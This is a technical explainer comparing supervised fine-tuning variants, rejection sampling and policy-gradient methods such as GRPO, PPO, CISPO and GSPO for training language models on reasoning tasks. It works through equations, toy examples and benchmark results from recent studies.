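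Their experiments also show that the method that works differs from the one they derive. The derivation concerns the probability of the whole response, so the matching correction would multiply the loss by that probability. When they tried this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the average score was 15.8%, slightly below the untrained model's 15.9%. The weights were far too small and uneven. A 500-token solution whose tokens have an average probability of 0.81 has a total probability below $10^{-45}$. Weighting by the geometric mean of the token probabilities gave 17.2%, while weighting each token's loss by its own probability gave 31.6%. This last method maximises the expected number of demonstration tokens that the model would predict correctly given the tokens before them, rather than the expected exact-match reward.

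A more plausible explanation is that the method helps by ignoring tokens to which the model assigns low probability. *Beyond Log Likelihood* tested this by removing tokens with probability below 0.2 from SFT. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary SFT averaged 22.7%, maximising probability averaged 36.5%, and SFT without the unlikely tokens averaged 38.2%. Removing those tokens achieved the whole gain even though the remaining tokens kept their inverse-probability weights, which are as high as 5 for a token with probability 0.2. In another test, on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the least probable tenth of tokens caused most of the harm from SFT, and training on only the most probable tenth beat ordinary SFT by a wide margin. The paper concludes that unlikely tokens act mainly as noise for a model that already knows the subject.

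Sharpening may also account for part of the gain. At temperature 1.0 a model occasionally samples an unlikely token, and one bad token can spoil a long solution. A sharper model samples unlikely tokens less often. The four-answer example shows the effect for training on a model's own correct responses. Rejection sampling pushes the logits by (0.45, 0.15, −0.40, −0.20). Multiplying each kept answer's weight by its probability, 0.30 for A and 0.10 for B, changes this to (0.15, 0, −0.10, −0.05), so the first update no longer raises B's logit even though B is correct.

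The size of Dynamic Fine-Tuning's advantage over SFT is uncertain too. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *GFT*, trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as Wu and colleagues on 100,000 examples from the same dataset. Dynamic Fine-Tuning scored 64.4% on the MATH benchmark, close to the 64.9% that Wu and colleagues measured on a 500-problem subset of it. But SFT scored 60.7% instead of 43.8%, so the gap was 4 points instead of 21. The untrained model also scored higher, at 46.5% instead of 31.7%, which suggests that the two groups prompted or sampled from the models differently.

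### Models that don't know the subject

If a model gives a token a low probability because it lacks the relevant knowledge, ignoring the token prevents the model from acquiring that knowledge. *Beyond Log Likelihood* measured a model's prior knowledge of three subjects by the average probability it gave to the training tokens. This average was about 0.8 for mathematics, 0.5 for medical reasoning and 0.01 for puzzles about words drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters.

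On the medical data, the two losses performed about equally. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, SFT averaged 47.2% over ten benchmarks and maximising probability averaged 45.9%. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the figures were 33.6% and 33.8%. On the puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2% exactly after SFT, while maximising probability left it at 0%. Maximising probability also made its answers less similar to the correct ones than before training, with similarity falling from 44.9 to 10.2 on a scale of 100. When training maximises probability, the few tokens to which the model already assigns high probability dominate the update.

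Wu and colleagues found the same limitation with factual questions. On Natural Questions, a set of search queries with answers in Wikipedia, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while Dynamic Fine-Tuning lowered it from 31.2% to 30.1%.

The better choice of loss also depends on model size. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, the advantage of maximising probability over SFT on mathematics tasks increased with model size from 3 to 32 billion parameters. In general instruction tuning, SFT did better at 3 billion parameters and maximising probability did better at 14 billion. A developer can measure the average token probability before training and use it to choose the loss, though a model can also assign high probability to wrong answers.

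### Anchoring the model to its starting point

Dynamic Fine-Tuning contains a feedback loop. Tokens that become more probable gain weight, which makes them more probable still, and tokens that become less probable lose it. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports that the model drifts far from its starting point as a result, and adds a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the forward KL from the base model to the trained one. The penalty pushes the logit of every token $v$ by

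$$\lambda \left( \pi_{\text{base}}(v) - \pi_\theta(v) \right)$$

This push remains even when a token becomes improbable. With the paper's $\lambda$ of 0.05, a token whose probability has fallen from 0.30 to 0.01 gets a push of +0.0145. If it is the demonstrated token, Dynamic Fine-Tuning by itself adds only 0.0099.

The anchor helped most with medical questions. After training on 10,000 of them, LLaMA-2-7B averaged 33.4% with SFT, 29.2% with Dynamic Fine-Tuning and 42.0% with Dynamic Fine-Tuning plus the anchor, compared with 31.4% before training. SFT with a KL penalty reached only 31.0%, so the gain depends on combining the penalty with Dynamic Fine-Tuning's weighting. With 100,000 medical examples, Dynamic Fine-Tuning beat SFT even without the anchor, by 38.1% to 35.7%, so SFT isn't always better for subjects that depend on factual knowledge. The anchor made less difference in mathematics.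 It raised the average for Qwen2.5-7B from 26.0% to 30.5% with 100,000 examples, but lowered it from 27.7% to 27.2% with 30,000.

### SFT as a lower bound on expected reward

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, connect SFT to reward without averaging over the model's samples. They assume that the data come from a sampling policy $\mu$ and that someone has kept only the successful responses. With rewards $R$ of 1 and 0, the inequality $u \ge 1 + \log u$ gives

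$$p = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[ \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)}\, R(y) \right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[ R(y) \left( 1 + \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)} \right) \right]$$

On the right-hand side, only the average of $R \log \pi_\theta$ depends on the parameters, and this average is the SFT objective on the successful responses. SFT on curated data therefore maximises a lower bound on the pass rate.

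The bound is exact when the model equals $\mu$ and loosens as training moves the model away. In the four-answer example with $\mu$ as the starting model, the pass rate and the bound are both 0.40 at first. When SFT reaches its target of (0.75, 0.25, 0, 0), the pass rate is 1 and the bound is 0.77. A model that always answers A also has a pass rate of 1, but its bound is minus infinity because it never gives the other correct answer.

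To tighten the bound, Qin and Springenberg multiply each response's weight by $q/\mu$, where $q$ is a freely chosen auxiliary distribution. If $q$ equals $\mu$, the weight is 1 and the method is SFT. If $q$ is the current model, the weight is the importance ratio and the update is an exact policy gradient. They choose an intermediate $q$ because extreme ratios make training noisy. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses the method as a baseline and clips the weights with the values 0.2 and 1.8, following the original settings.

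Importance-weighted SFT doesn't down-weight unlikely tokens at the start of training. If a token has a probability of 0.01 under both $\mu$ and the model, its weight is 1, compared with 0.01 in Dynamic Fine-Tuning. When Wu and colleagues compared the two methods on five models, Dynamic Fine-Tuning did better on four, by 1.3 to 4.2 points, and importance-weighted SFT did better on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 2.5 points. These differences imply that importance-weighted SFT averaged about 30% on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, far above plain SFT's 18%. Down-weighting unlikely tokens from the start is therefore not the only way to obtain such gains. On LLaMA-3.2-3B, however, importance-weighted SFT scored below plain SFT. In Qin and Springenberg's own experiments, it scored 66.7% on the 2024 AIME problems, more than SFT on the same data.

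### The success rate as a baseline

*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) sets one weight per question instead of one per token. Before each update, the model attempts the question twice, and the demonstration gets a weight of $1 - \hat{p}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of correct attempts, so the weight is 0, 0.5 or 1. Since a demonstration has a reward of 1, this weight is its advantage with $\hat{p}$ as the baseline.

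Unlike a baseline on the model's own responses, this baseline changes the average update, because it shifts training away from questions the model can already answer. Wen and colleagues therefore call their update a surrogate, not an algebraic identity. The method also has the opposite emphasis to Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which gives less weight to whatever the model assigns a low probability.

They trained small Qwen3 models on 10,000 multiple-choice mathematics questions with solutions from a much larger model. The table shows the 1.7-billion-parameter model's percentage accuracy on MATH-500 and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

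| | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.4 | 25.8 |
| SFT | 52.2 | 17.2 |
| Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning | 57.4 | 26.3 |
| GRPO, eight attempts per question | 59.4 | 28.8 |

The new weights mainly prevented the damage that SFT did. GRPO gained more but needed four times as many attempts. Multiple-choice questions make the success rate unreliable, because a lucky guess lowers the weight of a question the model can't solve.

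### Groups that mix demonstrations with the model's own responses

Gan and colleagues add negative weights with Group Fine-Tuning (GFT), which assembles eight responses to each question: one demonstration, three responses from a larger teacher model and four from the model in training. GFT normalises their rewards as GRPO does. If the four outside responses are correct and the model's own four are wrong, the advantages are +1 for the outside responses and −1 for the model's own. As in GRPO, the advantages are all zero when all eight responses are correct, so GFT stops training on questions that the model reliably answers correctly.

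The baseline averages out only for the half of the group that the model sampled. For the outside half it reduces the weight, as in Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning. GFT also multiplies the weight of a token by its probability if that probability is below a threshold, and leaves more probable tokens alone. (The printed gradient divides by the response's probability as well. That factor belongs to an average over the model's own samples, and GFT averages over the group.)

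On MATH, GFT brought Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to 70.5%, compared with 66.0% for GRPO and 64.4% for Dynamic Fine-Tuning. Without the teacher's responses, it reached 68.1%. GFT used 10,000 questions with eight responses each, while the SFT variants used 100,000 questions, so the amount of training text was similar. On DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct, however, GFT scored 44.8% on MATH, below the 46.5% of plain SFT.

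### SFT as inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Imitation* that SFT is equivalent to one such method, inverse soft-Q learning, when later rewards count as much as early ones and no extra penalty restricts the rewards.

They treat the logit of token $a$ after the text $s$ as a value $Q(s,a)$ and define the value of the text itself as $V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. The softmax then gives $\log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Appending $a$ to $s$ always produces the same longer text $s'$, so $Q(s,a)$ is the token's reward $r(s,a)$ plus $V(s')$. Hence

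$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s)$$

When we sum this over a response, all the values cancel except the prompt's, which is the same for every response. The log-probabilities of a trained SFT model therefore act as a reward for each token.

Wu and colleagues assume a reward that only an exact copy of the demonstration receives. Li and colleagues describe a reward that emerges from training and applies to every token of any response, including responses that aren't in the dataset. Both accounts fit the same SFT gradient, so the gradient doesn't determine which reward SFT uses. The claim that the reward is badly chosen therefore applies to only one of the possible descriptions.

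The inferred reward adds no outside information, and maximising it together with the policy's entropy would give back the SFT model itself. Li and colleagues instead reward each token by its log-probability under the final SFT model minus its log-probability under a checkpoint from halfway through training. This favours tokens that became more likely in the second half. The subtraction also reduces a bias towards short responses, which arises because log-probabilities are never positive, so each extra token can only lower their sum.

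To illustrate, they changed a factor of 1.2 to 2.2 in a correct solution about overtime pay, and the wrong digit received a low reward. They then trained four SFT models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with REINFORCE on this reward, using the same prompts as before. This training improved the models' results on instruction-following benchmarks, although the reward came entirely from the original demonstrations.

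## Do policy gradients beat rejection sampling, and if so why?

For a single question, GRPO and online rejection sampling change a model in the same average direction. If GRPO produces a better model, the cause must be something other than that average direction. One possible cause is that GRPO trains on recent responses, while rejection sampling often uses responses from the initial model. GRPO also learns from failed responses, which rejection sampling discards. Finally, GRPO ignores prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong, which may focus training on more useful prompts. Most comparisons of the two methods change several of these factors at once.

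### Rounds of sampling and filtering

Zelikman and colleagues introduced the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR) in 2022. The model writes one solution to each problem by greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable next token. When the model fails a problem, STaR puts the answer in the prompt and asks for reasoning that leads to it. STaR then fine-tunes on the solutions with correct answers and repeats the process. Xiong, Yao and colleagues note in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) that each round retrains the original pretrained model instead of the latest one.

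Reinforced Self-Training (ReST; Gulcehre et al., 2023) samples several responses to each prompt and weights them by a reward. Its successor, ReST-EM (Singh et al.), keeps only the correct responses. According to *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar et al., 2025), ReST-EM also restarts from the original model in every round. In STaR and ReST-EM, the latest model therefore generates the responses, but the original model is trained on them. In every round after the first, this makes the data off-policy from the first update.

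In 2024, *DeepSeekMath* compared one-off rejection sampling, online rejection sampling and GRPO on a 1.3-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT. The two forms of rejection sampling performed about equally well early in training, but the online form was clearly better later. We would expect this if fresh samples matter, because the model still resembles its starting point at first, so both forms train on similar responses.

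GRPO did better than online rejection sampling, but the two methods also scored responses differently. Rejection sampling checked whether the final answer was correct, while GRPO used a reward model that gives graded scores. These scores usually differ even among responses that are all wrong, so those responses still get non-zero advantages and aren't filtered out. Filtering therefore can't explain GRPO's lead in this experiment, but the graded scores or the negative weights could.

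### Rejection sampling with fresh responses

Xiong and colleagues compared the methods using the same answer check. Their online rejection-sampling baseline is Reward-ranked Fine-Tuning (RAFT). Each iteration used 1,024 prompts from a pool of about 860,000 mathematics problems, with four responses per prompt. RAFT++ adds importance ratios and clipping for repeated updates on the same responses.

The table gives average accuracy in percent on three mathematics benchmarks, with 16 sampled responses per problem. REINFORCE here uses rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline.

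| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ came within 0.2 points of GRPO on the larger model and 0.8 points on the smaller one, without training on any failures. Plain RAFT was 4.0 and 2.5 points behind, so most of its gap with GRPO came from how it handled reused responses.

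Although the final scores were similar, RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first, slowed down after about 100 iterations, and then fell behind. The entropy of its next-token choices dropped much faster than GRPO's. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to this loss of variety, because a model that keeps writing the same solutions seldom discovers new ones.

They tested this explanation by raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, which lets training increase the probability of unlikely tokens a little further in each round. Entropy became more stable, and RAFT++ did better late in training. Training on failed responses is therefore not the only way to preserve variety.

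### Prompts whose responses all agree

GRPO also beat plain REINFORCE, by 2.4 points on the Qwen model and 4.2 on the Llama model. To find out why, Xiong and colleagues added parts of GRPO to REINFORCE and trained the Llama model again. Removing prompts with only wrong responses raised the training reward the most, while removing prompts with only correct responses did little. Once both kinds were removed, dividing by the standard deviation added almost nothing. They conclude that GRPO's main advantage comes from discarding prompts with only wrong responses.

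Prompts whose four responses are all wrong can do harm because REINFORCE gives each response a weight of −1. By the baseline identity, the gradient contributions of equally weighted responses average to zero over the model's own responses. If the model almost never answers a question correctly, the four wrong responses therefore add mostly noise to the gradient.

The variant that subtracts the group's mean reward doesn't fit this conclusion, however. It sets all the weights to zero when the responses are all correct or all wrong, so it ignores the same prompts that filtering removes. Yet it didn't improve the reward, and it moved the model further from its starting point. The variants also differ on the remaining prompts. With one correct response in four, REINFORCE uses weights of +1 and −1, and subtracting the mean changes them to +1.5 and −0.5. The experiment shows that prompts with only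 wrong responses can harm REINFORCE, but not that filtering alone accounts for GRPO's performance.

This result also doesn't explain a lead over rejection sampling, which already ignores prompts without a correct response. GRPO also ignores prompts whose responses are all correct, which can help preserve variety. Suppose a model always answers a question correctly, half the time with A and half the time with B. GRPO makes no update on this question, while rejection sampling raises the probability of whichever answer it draws. One full step on a single answer changes the split to 73% and 27%. The average over both possible draws is still an even split, but repeated draws can move an individual training run far from it.

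In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue that filtering explains why reinforcement learning generalises better than SFT in models that process images and text. They sampled eight responses to each training example and called the example easy if all were correct, hard if none was, and medium otherwise. They then ran SFT on the dataset's own labels, leaving out some of these groups. The table shows average accuracy in percent on four image benchmarks that differ from the training data.

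| | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on all examples | 56.5 | 57.6 |
| GRPO | 58.3 | 59.5 |
| SFT on medium examples | 59.0 | 60.4 |
| SFT on easy and medium examples | 59.4 | 62.1 |

On these tasks, removing the hard examples was enough for SFT to do better than GRPO. The best variant kept the easy examples, so the benefit comes from removing the hard ones rather than from concentrating on medium difficulty, as GRPO does. The hard examples also produced the largest gradients.

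Rejection sampling has less to gain from such a filter, because it has no correct responses to hard examples. Lu and colleagues compared rejection sampling with GRPO in a separate test on reasoning about images. With rejection sampling, which trains on the model's own correct responses, the smaller model averaged 47.6% and the larger one 53.2%, compared with 48.1% and 53.1% with GRPO. GRPO had no clear lead, and neither method beat ordinary SFT on solutions from a larger model.

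### What failed responses add

With on-policy data, training only on correct responses and training only on failures both follow $\nabla p$, the gradient of the pass rate. The first method uses weights of $w_+ = 1$ for correct responses and $w_- = 0$ for failures, and the second uses $w_+ = 0$ and $w_- = -1$. The multiplier $w_+ - w_-$ from the derivation of the objectives is therefore 1 in both cases.

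In the four-answer example, both methods push the logits by (0.18, 0.06, −0.16, −0.08) on average, but their individual updates differ. Rewarding a sampled A pushes the logits by (0.70, −0.10, −0.40, −0.20), which lowers B's logit even though B is correct. Penalising a sampled C pushes them by (0.30, 0.10, −0.60, 0.20), which raises the logits of both correct answers but also that of the wrong answer D. Since real training takes sizeable steps based on a few samples, the two methods can produce different models.

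Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B both ways on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. The table gives their results in percent, including those for a version of REINFORCE that weights correct responses by +0.1 and failures by −1.

| | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct responses only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
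| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Weights of +0.1 and −1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training only on failures nearly matched GRPO's single-attempt accuracy and kept the initial model's pass@256 on MATH. Training only on correct responses lowered pass@256 by 5.7 points. The AIME competition has 30 problems, so the differences in its pass@256 amount to only a few problems.

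Entropy followed the same pattern, staying close to its initial level when the model trained on failures and falling quickly when it trained on correct responses, with GRPO in between. Zhu and colleagues point out that once the model answers a question reliably, training on failures stops by itself but training on correct responses continues.

Since penalties mainly move probability to tokens the model already favours, they work best when correct solutions are among the likely alternatives. Samineni and colleagues found a task on which penalties alone failed. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K and on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. All the methods used fresh samples, and the figures are accuracies in percent.

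| | GSM8K, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1 | 22.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Correct responses only | 51.7 | 75.0 | 44.0 | 53.6 |
| Failures only | 55.3 | 76.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Both, equally weighted | 55.7 | 76.4 | 37.9 | 65.9 |
| GRPO | 55.9 | 78.2 | 37.7 | 71.4 |

On Countdown, the initial models almost never succeeded, and they didn't learn to solve it from penalties alone. The smaller model also started near zero on GSM8K, yet penalties raised its accuracy to 55%. Its initial score probably reflects the answer format more than its ability, since DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct started at 0.07% on GSM8K in the same study, whereas *DeepSeekMath* reports 82.9% for that model.

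Samineni and colleagues call the equally weighted method filtered iterative SFT and conclude that GRPO is effectively a form of supervised learning. But a method that gives negative weights to a model's own failures is a policy gradient. Their results suggest that GRPO's exact weights often matter little, but they don't show that training can leave out the failures. Adding failures to the correct responses raised accuracy on GSM8K by 4.0 and 1.4 points for the two models. On Countdown, it raised the larger model's accuracy by 12 points and lowered the smaller model's by 6.

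How useful a wrong solution is for training may also depend on how close it is to being right. An answer check penalizes a solution with one mistake in the last line as much as one that makes no sense. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that near misses give a much stronger training signal than random wrong answers. It therefore trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning.

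### A controlled comparison with one-off sampling

*Is it RL or Data?* (Lakshya Chaudhry, October 2026) compares GRPO with one-off rejection sampling, using the same prompts and answer check for both. In each problem, the model has to apply filters and transformations to a range of integers and give a single number, such as the median of the values that remain. The model, Qwen3-4B-Base, was trained with LoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains small matrices added to them.

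There were three sets of prompts. The easy set had 100 problems that the initial model usually solved, and the mixed set had 100 problems split almost equally among easy, medium and hard. The curated set imitated GRPO's filter by keeping only the 73 problems from the mixed set that the initial model solved between one and seven times in eight attempts.

Rejection sampling drew 192 responses per prompt from the initial model before training. GRPO sampled from the current model at each of its 300 steps. Both had 19,200 responses on the easy and mixed sets, but rejection sampling had 14,016 on the curated set. Chaudhry tried nine settings for rejection sampling on each set and kept the best, but ran GRPO with a single untuned recipe. The table shows accuracy in percent on 300 test problems with greedy decoding, averaged over three runs. The initial model scored 67.3%.

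| | Easy prompts | Mixed prompts | Curated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off rejection sampling | 65.9 | 69.6 | 66.9 |
| GRPO | 74.3 | 78.8 | 77.8 |
| GRPO's lead | 8.4 | 9.2 | 10.9 |
| 95% interval | 4.8 to 12.1 | 4.8 to 13.7 | 6.7 to 15.1 |

Before training, Chaudhry registered hypotheses and a criterion for success that covered the 10.9-point comparison. Chaudhry added the other two comparisons after seeing the test results, but they have the advantage that both methods used the same number of responses.

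Rejection sampling barely changed greedy accuracy, so GRPO's lead over it is about as large as GRPO's gain over the initial model. With answers sampled at temperature 1.0, rejection sampling raised accuracy from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%, while GRPO reached 70% to 77%. A control run that rewarded any clearly stated final answer, right or wrong, reached 60%, so better formatting could account for all of rejection sampling's gain.

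More than half of GRPO's gain came from hard problems. The initial model solved 29% of them, the rejection-sampling models 23% to 30%, and the GRPO models 41% to 58%. Rejection sampling had few hard examples to learn from. A third of the prompts in the mixed set were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct responses, or 7%. Keeping every correct response causes this imbalance, and Chaudhry acknowledges that limiting the number kept per prompt might have narrowed the gap with GRPO. Changing how many responses to sample could also help. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) adjusts the sampling budget during training, and reports improvements for GRPO and PPO as well as RAFT.

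Chaudhry predicted that curating the prompts would recover most of GRPO's advantage. Instead, rejection sampling scored 2.7 points lower on the curated set than on the mixed one, with an interval from −5.2 to 0.0. Running the same model on another machine could change accuracy by nearly as much (2.3 points), so curating didn't help but may not have hurt either.

Curating removed 20 hard prompts and 7 easy ones, which may partly explain why it didn't help. With 192 attempts, the initial model had solved all but five of the mixed prompts at least once, so the filter must have discarded some rare successes on hard problems. GRPO reapplies its filter at every step. On the mixed prompts, the share of groups whose responses all agreed rose from 26–29% early in training to 61–70% at the end.

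An additional experiment tested fresher samples by splitting rejection sampling on the curated set into three rounds, each with 64 responses per prompt from the latest model. This raised accuracy by 3.2 points (interval 0.2 to 6.2), or about 30% of the 10.9-point gap to GRPO. However, the extra rounds also added more updates and more correct responses, and the gain is again not far above the variation between machines. GRPO still led by 7.7 points, a difference that combines the effects of using failed responses, resampling 300 times instead of three, a higher learning rate and more responses.

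Models trained with GRPO also produced longer responses, and the program counted any response that reached 4,352 tokens as wrong. Even if every cut-off rejection-sampling response were correct and every cut-off GRPO response were wrong, GRPO would still lead by at least 6.0 points on every prompt set. On a separate set of harder problems, the limit cut off between 20% and 55% of GRPO responses in each run, so Chaudhry draws no conclusion from that set.

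With 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems, the initial model solved 98% and the GRPO models solved about 96%. GRPO made the model more reliable but did not raise its pass@64, although a starting score of 98% left almost no room for improvement.

### Why the two studies can both be right

Xiong and colleagues found almost no gap between RAFT++ and GRPO, while Chaudhry found a gap of 8 to 11 points. The most likely reason is that Chaudhry's rejection sampling trained on older responses. RAFT++ sampled from the current model in every iteration and drew on 860,000 problems. Chaudhry's main version of rejection sampling made four or eight passes over one set of responses to at most 100 prompts. Chaudhry states that the results don't contradict the earlier study.

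Differences in how the studies measured accuracy can't explain their disagreement. Xiong and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 1.0, and Chaudhry's gap is even wider when measured the same way, at 17 to 25 points.

Resampling also yields more correct responses to hard problems as the model improves, whereas a fixed dataset keeps its initial imbalance between easy and hard problems. The *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes training separate recommendation models with GRPO, then using a single round of rejection sampling to fine-tune one model on their accepted responses. This often failed to improve the accuracy of the model's top few recommendations.

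Fresh samples may not close the whole gap when prompts are scarce. Neither study tested rejection sampling that resamples at every step from about 100 prompts. By the end of training, the model would answer many of those prompts correctly every time. GRPO gives these prompts zero weight, but rejection sampling would keep training on them, which could make the model's responses less varied. Failed responses and filtering may therefore matter more with 100 prompts than with 860,000. An experiment could test this by sampling from the current model throughout and adding three changes one at a time: a limit on correct responses per prompt, the removal of solved prompts, and negative weights.

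## What goes wrong when the responses come from another policy?

A policy gradient averages over the current model's responses. If another policy $\mu$ produced the responses, averaging with the same weights no longer gives the gradient of expected reward. Training can slow down, settle on an inferior answer or badly degrade the model. An exact correction exists, but it is too noisy for long responses, so developers use approximations, each with its own bias.

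### The exact correction

Multiplying and dividing by $\mu(y)$ turns an average over the model's responses into an average over samples from $\mu$:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, R(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[ \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)}\, R(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y) \right]$$

Each response therefore needs an extra weight, the importance ratio $\pi_\theta(y)/\mu(y)$. In the four-answer example, suppose the initial model produced the responses with probabilities of 0.30, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.20, and one full step of rejection sampling has since changed these probabilities to 0.46, 0.11, 0.26 and 0.16. A sampled A then gets a ratio of about 1.5, because the current model would produce it more often, and a sampled C gets a ratio of about two thirds.

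The ratio for a response is the product of its token ratios. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the response gets a weight of about 21,000, and if each has a ratio of 0.99, the weight is about 0.00004. The weights still average to 1 over samples from $\mu$, but most of that average comes from rare responses with enormous weights. Suppose the token ratios are independent, with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. The variance of the product is then $1.01^{1000} - 1$, or about 21,000, and reducing the standard error of the average weight to 0.1 would take about two million responses.

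In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) study updates that give each response one weight and subtract a baseline that depends only on the prompt. They prove that, without a KL penalty, such an update leaves the best policy unchanged only if the weights at that policy are proportional to the whole-response ratio, except on responses with zero advantage.

A KL penalty can also keep off-policy training at the optimum once it gets there. At the optimum of the penalised objective, every response has the same reward after the penalty is subtracted. If the baseline is the average of this penalised reward, every advantage is zero there, so the update is zero whichever policy produced the responses. This does not ensure that training reaches the optimum. To bound how far from it training ends, Cao and colleagues have to assume that the data cover every policy the model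 might become.

### Ratios for single tokens

The usual substitute weights each token by its own ratio, $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})/\mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. In the example with ratios of 1.01, each token gets a weight of 1.01 instead of 21,000. The exact weight would also include the ratios of the other tokens. Those of the earlier tokens measure how much more often the current model reaches this partial text than $\mu$ does, and those of the later tokens correct for how the current model would continue it. Leaving them out biases the update. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that classical theory still guarantees improvement if the two policies are close enough.

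PPO and GRPO keep the policies close by clipping. For each token with advantage $A$ they maximise

$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

where the clip function limits the ratio to a range, usually 0.8 to 1.2. Take a token with an advantage of +1. At a ratio of 1.1 both terms equal 1.1, so the gradient passes and training raises the token's probability further. At 1.5 the clipped term is 1.2, which is the smaller of the two. Since it is a constant, its gradient is zero and the push stops. At 0.5 the unclipped term is the smaller, so training can still raise a rewarded token that has become less probable.

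With an advantage of −1, the cases reverse. At a ratio of 0.5, the unclipped term is −0.5 and the clipped term is −0.8. The minimum is the constant −0.8, so training stops lowering the token's probability. At a ratio of 1.5, the minimum is the unclipped −1.5, so training still lowers it.

Clipping stops a token from raising or lowering its own probability further once that probability passes a limit, but it doesn't reverse the change. The limit is relative to the token's old probability. With an upper limit of 20%, a rewarded token with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before it is clipped, while one with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. This is why a higher upper limit helped Xiong and colleagues' RAFT++ keep its responses varied.

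CISPO, introduced with the MiniMax-M1 model, clips the ratio used as a weight at a maximum value instead of discarding the token's gradient, so every token still contributes. The table compares the resulting token weights, with CISPO's maximum set to 1.2.

| | $A = +1$, ratio 0.5 | $A = +1$, ratio 1.5 | $A = -1$, ratio 0.5 | $A = -1$, ratio 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token ratio alone | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
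| PPO and GRPO | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| CISPO | 0.5 | 1.2 | −0.5 | −1.2 |
| No correction | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

PPO is biased because it leaves out tokens whose probability has already moved far in the intended direction, and CISPO because it gives too little weight to the tokens whose probability has risen most. Using token ratios adds further bias to both methods.

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) returns to one ratio per response but takes its root according to length:

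$$s = \left( \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} \right)^{1/|y|}$$

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. If all 1,000 ratios are 1.01, then $s$ is 1.01. If half of them are 1.1 and half are 0.9, then $s$ is 0.995, while the exact ratio is about 0.007. GSPO has low variance, but $s$ barely reflects how much the probability of a long response has changed. GSPO clips $s$ in the same way that PPO clips each token's ratio, so either all of a response's tokens contribute to the update or none do. *Apriel-Reasoner* (Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2026) uses GSPO to train a 15-billion-parameter model, on the grounds that the reward also belongs to the whole response and that a single ratio gives a steadier signal.

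### Leaving out the correction

The simplest choice is to apply REINFORCE to the old responses as if they were new. Yao and colleagues show with three possible actions that this can lead to the wrong result. The actions earn rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and the sampling policy chooses them with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The average reward is 0.58. With this as the baseline, the average push on each logit is the action's sampling probability times its advantage:

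$$0.3 \times (-0.58),\quad 0.6 \times 0.22,\quad 0.1 \times 0.42 \;=\; -0.174,\; 0.132,\; 0.042$$

These pushes stay the same however much the model changes, so the second action's logit grows three times as fast as the best action's, and the model ends up always choosing the second action. With on-policy samples, the average reward would eventually exceed 0.8, and the second action's advantage would turn negative.

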